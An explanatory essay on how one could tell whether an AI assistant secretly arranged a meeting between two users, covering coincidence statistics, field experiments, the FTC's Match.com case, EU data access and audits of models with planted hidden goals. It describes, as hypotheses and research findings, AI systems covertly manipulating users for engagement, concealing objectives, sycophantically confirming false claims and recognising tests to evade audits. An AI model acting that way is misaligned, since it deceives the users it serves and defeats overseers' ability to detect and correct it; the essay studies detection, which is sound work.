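Suppose the assistant has a million users, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per week of a chance meeting as striking as Ana's. On average, ten users a week will have such a meeting even if the assistant does nothing. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller made this argument in a 1989 paper on coincidences. *A Statistician's Approach to Coincidences (Part 3)* (Beitman and MacIsaac, 2016) quotes them as writing that "with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen". In a country of 250 million people, something that happens to one person in a million each day would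 happen about 250 times a day and close to 100,000 times a year.

Memory makes coincidences seem even more significant. Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, also notes the same paper's point that people remember notable events and forget ordinary ones. Ana will remember meeting Ben in a bookshop, but she has already forgotten the other shops she visited that month, where she met nobody.

She may also accept a partial match. In the earlier example, about one person in a thousand had all ten traits, but about one in six had at least seven. If Ben repaired radios and read Polish poetry but loved parties, she might well decide the description was wrong about parties.

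Beitman and MacIsaac object to dismissing coincidences this way, because no statistician has said how large a "truly large" number has to be and because a surprising coincidence can lead to a real discovery. In 1978 the same number turned up in two distant branches of mathematics, and mathematicians who refused to attribute it to chance found a deep connection. The objection is partly fair, since knowing that ten lucky meetings are expected each week doesn't tell Ana whether hers was one of them.

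A coincidence can also have a cause that nobody planned. Nautilus' *Coincidences in My Life Have Me Wondering* (2026) describes a backpacker who met an American called Chris at Khartoum airport, then again at the main post office in Nairobi, in a village in Malawi, and in a car that stopped while the backpacker was hitchhiking. Backpackers crossing Africa probably use many of the same roads and stopping places, so such meetings are more likely than they seem. Ana and Ben both like poetry in translation and live within reach of the same bookshop, so they might eventually have met there without an assistant.

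Ana has enough reason to ask the company about her meeting, but she should still think it much more likely that she was lucky. In the invented scheme described earlier, a service with a million users could create about 50 couples from one round of suggestions. If the assistant ran one round a week, about 110 users would have a striking meeting that week instead of ten, so a meeting like Ana's would be 11 times as likely. If she had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that such a scheme existed, she should now think there is a 10 per cent chance.

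An employee of the operator who could count all 110 meetings would have no such doubt. A smaller scheme that added only three striking meetings a week would be harder to notice, because the normal weekly variation is also about three. Over a year, though, it would add 156 meetings to an expected 520, when normal variation would be only about 23. To notice the excess, the employee would need to know how many striking meetings usually happen by chance, which seems hard to know for a service that had always staged some.

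### The pizzas in Dolores Park

AI agents organised a story reading in San Francisco in June 2025. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that after she read their story aloud, the agents decided to thank her with food. She asked for cheese pizza. The agents tried one delivery website after another but had no credit card.

A man in sports clothes came over the hill and asked whether anyone would like some cheese pizza, because his running group had bought far too much for its annual picnic. According to AI Digest, this was a few minutes after one of the agents had tried to order some. The runners had been sitting out of earshot and had nothing to do with the event.

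Schiavo says the man brought three pizzas, but a message from another guest, quoted in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, mentions only two. The guest confirmed to one of the agents that it hadn't ordered anything and added, "We were all pretty spooked." Schiavo briefly wondered whether an agent had made fake calls to the runners to get them to abandon their picnic, but thought it probably hadn't.

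To the guests in the park, the episode looked just like a successful plan. The agents had announced their goal and been seen pursuing it, and within minutes it happened, even with the right topping. The best evidence that the plan hadn't worked was the record of the agents failing to place an order. If the agents had worked in private, as an ordinary assistant does, the guests would have had little evidence besides the timing.

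They would also have had to remember everything the agents had failed to get. For example, no stranger had turned up with a venue or a mailing list.

### Seeing a plan, or missing one

Schiavo dropped her suspicion quickly, but others might not. Micky Small went to a second meeting with her promised soulmate after nobody had come to the first. Someone inclined to believe an AI is guiding their life could treat every pleasant surprise as confirmation. If Ana wrongly concludes the assistant arranged her meeting with Ben, she may trust it with decisions it can't make, or wonder whether Ben was involved. Asking the assistant may not help, because a model that tends to agree with its users might falsely confirm that it arranged the meeting.

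The opposite mistake is to attribute a staged meeting to luck. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* suggests that people attribute an event to chance when they have looked for a cause and found nothing more plausible. It also argues that a strong sense of coincidence can be a useful sign of an unknown cause. Ana would probably stop looking early. She went to the shop for a book and the shop had it, so she can already explain why she was there. She is also happy, so she has no particular reason to keep looking.

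When a chatbot promises a soulmate and fails to produce one, the user is angry and has a transcript that journalists can investigate. When a secret introduction succeeds, the couple happily tell people how they met, without knowing that a system arranged it. Public records of AI incidents would therefore contain many more broken promises than staged romances, even if staged romances were common.

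The absence of a confirmed case is some evidence that staging is rare, but its strength depends on how likely a scheme would be to become public. If that chance is one in five, the absence of a confirmed case should lower a 1 per cent estimate that a scheme exists to about 0.8 per cent. It would be much stronger evidence if the operator's employees could easily spot a scheme and were willing to talk about it.

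People in different positions could notice different things. The table below compares three hypotheses. Under ordinary service, the assistant recommends the bookshop to Ana and Ben for separate reasons. Under an operator's engagement target, the company has deliberately built the assistant to pair users in whatever way brings the most users back. Under a learned goal, the company rewards return visits without mentioning pairs, and training has produced an assistant that arranges meetings. The outside researcher has chats donated by some users, including Ana and Ben, but no access to the company's systems.

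| Observer | Ordinary service | Operator's engagement target | Learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A useful tip, then a man she likes | The same; over the years, perhaps several men she likes but doesn't stay with | The same; perhaps another tip if she misses Ben the first time |
| Ben | A useful tip, then a woman who shares some of his interests | The same; he has never seen Ana's description | The same; he has never seen Ana's description |
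| Outside researcher | Tips that follow each user's requests, with some overlap between people who have similar interests | Tips that bring pairs of users together more often than their interests and habits would explain | The same pattern, with nothing in the chats to show whether anyone designed it |
| Member of the operator's staff | No code or reward that links one user's chats to another's | Code, instructions or a reward for pairing users | A reward for return visits and no mention of pairs, but perhaps signs that the assistant used Ben's chats when it wrote to Ana |

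## What tests could outsiders run?

Ana could ask the assistant whether it sent Ben, but its answer would be weak evidence. Changing something and checking whether the assistant's behaviour changes gives better evidence, because very different goals can look the same to someone who only watches. An outsider with a few test accounts can change what those accounts tell the assistant, while the operator can change nearly everything else.

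### Test accounts and surveys

Suppose researchers open accounts for two fake users, Ana and Ben, and give both an interest that few real users would share, such as one obscure model of Hungarian radio. In half of the runs, Ana's messages describe an imagined partner who repairs that radio. In the other half, her messages are just as long but describe a holiday. Ben's messages are identical in every run.

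If the assistant mentions the bookshop to Ben more often when Ana has described someone like him, nothing in Ben's own chats can explain the difference, so information must have passed from her account to his. The result wouldn't show why, since an openly advertised introductions feature would produce it too. But if the operator says that it keeps users' chats separate, the result would show that the operator is mistaken or lying.

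Another pair of accounts could test whether the operator's interests affect what the assistant does. Two fake Anas send the same messages, except that one adds that she may cancel her subscription. If the assistant tells only that Ana about the bookshop, it may be trying to keep her subscribed. It may also have taken her remark as a sign that she was bored, so the researchers would need a third Ana who sounds just as bored but plans to stay.

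Economists have used this method to detect discrimination. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented CVs and assigned the names at random. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. The study that used a GPT model to say goodbye to companion apps was a simpler test of the same kind, since it also needed no help from the companies.

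Finding nothing would be much less informative. A fake Ana has no location history and hasn't spent a year confiding in the assistant late at night, so a system that singles out susceptible users might ignore her. The operator might also detect and block the test accounts.

Researchers could instead start with real couples and ask how they met, as sociologists already do in surveys. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, found that about 39 per cent of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 met online. Such a survey would not count Ana and Ben as having met online, because they would truthfully answer that they met in a bookshop.

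A more useful survey would ask both partners why they were there that day and invite them to donate their chats with any assistant. Suppose a service with a million users staged 50 couples a week, as in the earlier invented scheme, and its users formed 50,000 new couples a year. About 5 per cent of those couples would be staged, so a survey of 1,000 would include roughly 50 of them. Researchers reading those couples' chats would find that an assistant had suggested the same place to both people, at about the same time.

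Some couples whose meetings weren't staged would have such chats too, because people with similar interests get similar tips. The researchers would need a comparison group, such as pairs of strangers with the same interests who live in the same area. Even if such chats were more common among the couples than in the comparison group, the assistant might not have paired them deliberately, because sending everyone who likes poetry to the same shop at the same quiet hour would also create couples.

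### Switching the suggestions off

With the operator's help, researchers could randomly choose some users and stop the assistant from suggesting places to them. Companies can do this easily, as experiments at OkCupid and LinkedIn showed. If those users returned less often than other users, the suggestions must have been bringing people back, but perhaps only because people liked the places.

To separate the effect of the shop from the effect of the meeting, the researchers could make the same suggestions at different times. Ana would get her tip on Tuesday and Ben his on Thursday. Both would still hear about a good shop, but they would be much less likely to meet there. If return visits fell, the meetings would be part of what brings people back. This would show that the assistant has an incentive to arrange meetings, though it might have produced them without aiming to.

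Suppose half of users return within a week without the suggestions, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the suggestions make no difference. They also want 80 per cent "power", which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

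The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people in each group.

That number holds only if what happens to one user has no effect on any other, which can't be true of matchmaking. Suppose the whole five-point rise comes from meetings, and a meeting requires both people to get a suggestion. If the researchers switch suggestions on for a random half of users, each person in that half can meet, on average, only half of their possible partners, so the rise shrinks to 2.5 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times the sample, or about 6,270 people in each group.

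Competition for partners can instead make the suggestions look more effective than they are. Without the assistant, Ben might have met a woman whose suggestions were turned off. If Ana's group gains five points only by taking partners from the other group, which loses five, the test will show a ten-point benefit, even though turning the suggestions on for everyone would produce no benefit.

One remedy is to switch the suggestions on or off for whole towns, since most people meet partners who live nearby. But people in the same town resemble each other, so each additional person there adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users per town and ρ measures how alike they are. With 1,000 users per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, and each group would need around 17,000 people from 17 or 18 towns.

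A further difficulty is that some of the users may be bots. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) study this problem in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*. They simulated a dating platform with 200 users, half of them humans and half bots posing as humans. A language model played everyone, with instructions that made the humans optimistic and the bots cynical. In each round, users saw four discussion threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. The researchers tested the effect of replacing one thread with a story about a happy couple who had met on the platform. Threads with more replies appeared in more people's feeds, so one user's reaction could affect everyone else.

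The story raised engagement by 0.505 actions per round among humans and lowered it by 0.418 among bots. Averaged over all users, engagement rose by 0.043, which a researcher could easily mistake for no effect. If outcomes varied equally in both cases, detecting the average effect would take about 140 times as many users as detecting the effect on humans.

Overman and colleagues estimated the story's effect on humans without knowing which accounts were human. They gave each account a probability of being human and formed groups with different shares of likely humans and different exposure to the story. They then used the change in each group's average over time to estimate how humans would behave if everyone saw the story and if nobody did. With a fairly good classifier, the estimates were off by 0.037 on average. The opposite reactions came from the researchers' instructions, so the simulation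 tests the method but provides no evidence about real dating sites.

The same cancellation could hide an effect on Ana and Ben. If their meeting made Ana use the assistant more and Ben use it less, the average over all users might not change. Researchers should therefore report results separately for users who have described a partner and users who fit such a description.

### Changing what the operator gains

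The tests so far show how the suggestions affect people. To find out whether the operator's interests influence whom the assistant picks, researchers could change how much the operator earns from a return visit without changing what would be good for users. For example, the operator could give a random half of new customers a prepaid one-year subscription, while the other half pay monthly and can leave at any time. A customer would want the same kind of partner under either plan. If monthly customers got weaker matches than prepaid ones, the best explanation would be that the service picks partners partly to keep people paying.

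This test needs a measure of match quality, and nobody can predict attraction well. Researchers would have to wait and ask people how their meetings went, or whether they were still together six months later. They could skip the wait by comparing the service's own compatibility scores, if it calculates any. For example, a service might score Ben a 9 and another man a 5 as matches for Ana. If it introduces her to the second man only when she pays monthly, there is no obvious innocent explanation.

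Finding no difference would have several possible explanations. The assistant might not have data on who has prepaid. It might also have learned to pursue return visits for their own sake, and so treat both groups alike even though only one earns the operator anything extra. To test for this second possibility, the operator would have to train two copies of the assistant, one with a reward for return visits and one without, and compare how often each sends compatible users to the same place. The difference would show what the assistant had learned from the reward, but training a second copy of a large model could be very expensive.

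### Examining the model

Auditors who can examine the model itself have practised on models trained to have hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Its training included invented documents about these programs' supposed quirks, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these quirks even when this made its answers worse, and it learned not to reveal that it was doing so.

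Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer would, and it failed. With only four teams, skill or luck may explain part of the difference. The training data also gave the first three teams a large advantage, because it contained the documents describing the quirks.

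*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger collection for this kind of practice, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and do not disclose it when asked directly. One behaviour is secret loyalty to a country, and another is excessive deference to the user. The researchers also built an AI investigator that chooses among auditing tools and works without human help. The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. To test Ana's assistant, such a tool could write prompts from thousands of versions of Ana, some lonely and some busy, and investigators could check which of them the assistant tells about the bookshop.

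The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and models better trained not to confess were harder to audit. Results from one kind of planted secret may therefore be a poor guide to results from another.

They may be an even poorer guide to a goal that nobody planted. Marks and colleagues knew which goal they had planted, so they could tell each team whether it had found it. If Ana's assistant learned to arrange meetings because meetings bring people back, its training data would contain no document about matchmaking, only millions of ordinary conversations with a number attached to each. The goal might also be less tidy than a planted one, perhaps working only in some moods or cities and mixed up with habits such as recommending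 bookshops to bored people. Auditors who found nothing could not tell whether they had missed a goal or there was none.

Outside reviewers of commercial models can sometimes see more than the public does. Anthropic gave an unredacted copy of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials, to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR thought that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve it in places.

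METR's review also covers what Anthropic redacted from the public version. A similar review would be useful for Ana's assistant as well, because an outsider who read only the operator's published account might get too favourable a view.

The reviewers would have to ask about matchmaking in particular, though, because a model that is very unlikely to sabotage anything may still be able to arrange a meeting by recommending the same bookshop to two people.

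### What a dating company's records contained

Company records provided the evidence in the most relevant legal case so far. In September 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Match Group over its dating site Match.com. People could join the site for free but had to subscribe to read their messages. When a free member received a message, the site sent an email with a line such as "You caught his eye" and invited the member to pay.

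According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), many of these messages came from accounts that Match had already flagged as probable frauds. In its own analysis, Match counted 499,691 subscriptions bought from June 2016 to May 2018 within 24 hours of an advertisement for a fraudulent message. Some of those people would have subscribed that day anyway, so the count doesn't show how many subscriptions the messages caused, but it does show that Match was measuring the connection.

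The complaint's most telling allegation is that Match protected subscribers from suspected fraud but not free members. If a flagged account sent three emails to subscribers and three to free members, Match allegedly held back the emails to subscribers until it had finished checking for fraud, but delivered the emails to free members immediately. Both groups had the same interest in avoiding a swindler, but the free members had not yet paid. This resembles the experiment with prepaid subscriptions, except that the company's own practice had already produced the results and investigators only had to find them.

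The FTC says that about 4 million messages that Match would have withheld from subscribers reached 2.25 million free members between June 2016 and early May 2018. More than 250,000 of the recipients, or about one in nine, subscribed within a day. About 88 per cent of the accounts whose messages Match withheld turned out to be fraudulent.

Test accounts might have revealed part of this. A researcher could have opened a free account and a paid one and sent the same suspicious email to both. If only the free account received it, the researcher would have known that Match treated the two differently. But outsiders could not have learned that the company had flagged the sender, or that it was tracking how many people subscribed afterwards.

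Match denied the allegations, saying the FTC had misrepresented internal emails and "relied on cherry-picked data", according to ABC News' *FTC accuses Match.com of tricking people into buying paid subscriptions* (2019). The company agreed to pay $14 million to settle the case, according to Morris (2025), in *Match Group agrees to pay $14 million to the FTC for misleading ads*. The settlement terms, as summarized in the FTC's *Match Group, Inc*, cover misleading guarantees, locked accounts and the difficulty of cancelling. They do not mention the flagged messages, so the settlement does not prove the FTC's allegations about them.

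A similar search at Ana's operator might find an instruction to pair lonely users, or a weekly chart of subscriptions renewed after introductions. If training had produced the behaviour unnoticed, investigators would find a reward for return visits but no such chart, and the staff would be as surprised as Ana.

### Researchers' access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers, who can't issue subpoenas, a way to get company data. It applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) lets eligible researchers get data that is already public on a service's interface. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre.

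Histories of this kind would be very useful for studying staged encounters, and so would the results of companies' own experiments on users. Researchers asked for those results to be included while the EU was working out the rules, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) describes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. If an operator had ever switched off its suggestions for some users, researchers might be able to analyse the results without running a new test.

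The European Commission (2025) says that applicants must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" to society or companies' efforts to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge. They must also be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A regulator in the country where the company has its European base decides on each application, and for most of these companies that country is Ireland.

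The route opened in October 2025, and progress has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. Bruns reports that regulators had not approved any by mid-September. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, says only that it has requested data, although Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that it is already using its access to investigate Google.

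DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is one team's account of being refused data from TikTok. The team applied on the first possible day, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator told them they had failed on five of seven points. Among other things, they had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests.

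Researchers could not use this route to study a dating app, because the European Commission's list of very large services does not include one as of 6 November 2026. The list includes LinkedIn, so researchers could ask for data about how "People You May Know" chooses contacts. The only AI assistant on the list is ChatGPT, with 159.1 million monthly users.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Ana's conversations about her imagined partner may not count as searching, though. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the 159.1 million figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, and that nobody yet knows whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They see a case for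 treating chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess even without a separate designation.

A research team would also have to present secret matchmaking as a systemic risk. The risks the Commission names include harm to users' mental well-being and fundamental rights, so a scheme involving a million people might qualify, but Ana and Ben's meeting alone would not. Ana and Ben would first have to suspect something, but each could then use European data protection law to ask the operator for a copy of their personal data, and they could compare their chats.

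### An audit for Ana and Ben's service

The best feasible audit would combine several of these methods, with the operator's cooperation or under a regulator's order. Auditors would start with the records, because reading them takes little effort and helps determine which later tests make sense. They would look for instructions about introductions, the exact reward used in training, and any charts of the number of couples. They would also check whether the assistant can use one person's chats when it writes to another. If it can't, it has no way to choose Ben for Ana, so a deliberate pairing is very unlikely.

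If the assistant does have that information, the auditors would next rerun Thursday's chats in a sealed copy of the service, with Ana's and Ben's permission. They would load the version of the assistant that was running that day, restore both chats, and have it generate its message to Ben a thousand times. Then they would remove Ana's description and repeat the test. Nobody would have to go anywhere for this. If the bookshop came up in 30 per cent of the first set and 4 per cent of the second, the auditors would know that her description affected what the assistant told Ben.

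To test whether the assistant was aiming at a meeting, they could add to the same copy a dinner to which a friend had already invited both Ana and Ben. As a control, they would also try a dinner with other people, since any full diary might make the assistant suggest fewer outings. They would vary the wording, because an added sentence can affect a model's reply for reasons unrelated to its goal. They could also train a probe to look for Ben's whereabouts in the model's internal activity while it writes to Ana.

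The sealed copy can't show how often this happens to real people, so the auditors would also run a live test. In randomly chosen towns, the assistant could use only each person's own chats. The auditors would count how often it sends two compatible users to the same place in the same hour. If this happened to 2 per cent of compatible pairs with separate chats and 3 per cent with linked ones, the formula gives a required sample of about 3,820 pairs in each group, or perhaps ten times as many after correcting for assignment by town. That is feasible for a service with a million users. By contrast, detecting the staged couples through their effect on the average return rate required about 4 billion users per group in the earlier example.

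The four explanations of the meeting would survive or fail as follows:

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed instruction | The records contain no such instruction, and the assistant still pairs people when the auditors supply all of its instructions themselves |
| Habit | Removing Ana's description changes what the assistant tells Ben |
| Learned goal | The assistant keeps sending them to the shop when they are certain to meet anyway, or when finding a partner makes users leave |
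| Romantic story | The assistant still pairs them when Ana's chats contain facts about her tastes but no imagined partner |

The audit could rule out an instruction most firmly, because an instruction has to be written somewhere the assistant can read it. It could also rule out a simple habit, since a habit that responds only to Ben's own chats can't depend on Ana's. The story explanation is harder to rule out, because a model trained on thousands of romances might start one from two lists of hobbies, even if Ana had never mentioned a partner.

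A learned goal is the hardest explanation to rule out. If the assistant paired people in the tests and kept doing so when pairing no longer served that goal, the auditors could reject the goal as an explanation of that behaviour. If it never paired anyone, they could conclude only that it doesn't do so often in situations like those they tested, because it might have recognised the sealed copy as a test, or the goal might depend on something they didn't vary.

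All of this also requires the operator to have kept the version of the model that was in use when Ana met Ben. Companies update their assistants often, and Ana might not become suspicious until years after the wedding. If the operator had deleted the old version by then, the auditors could test its successor, but they could no longer rerun the original model on the events of the Thursday when she met Ben.
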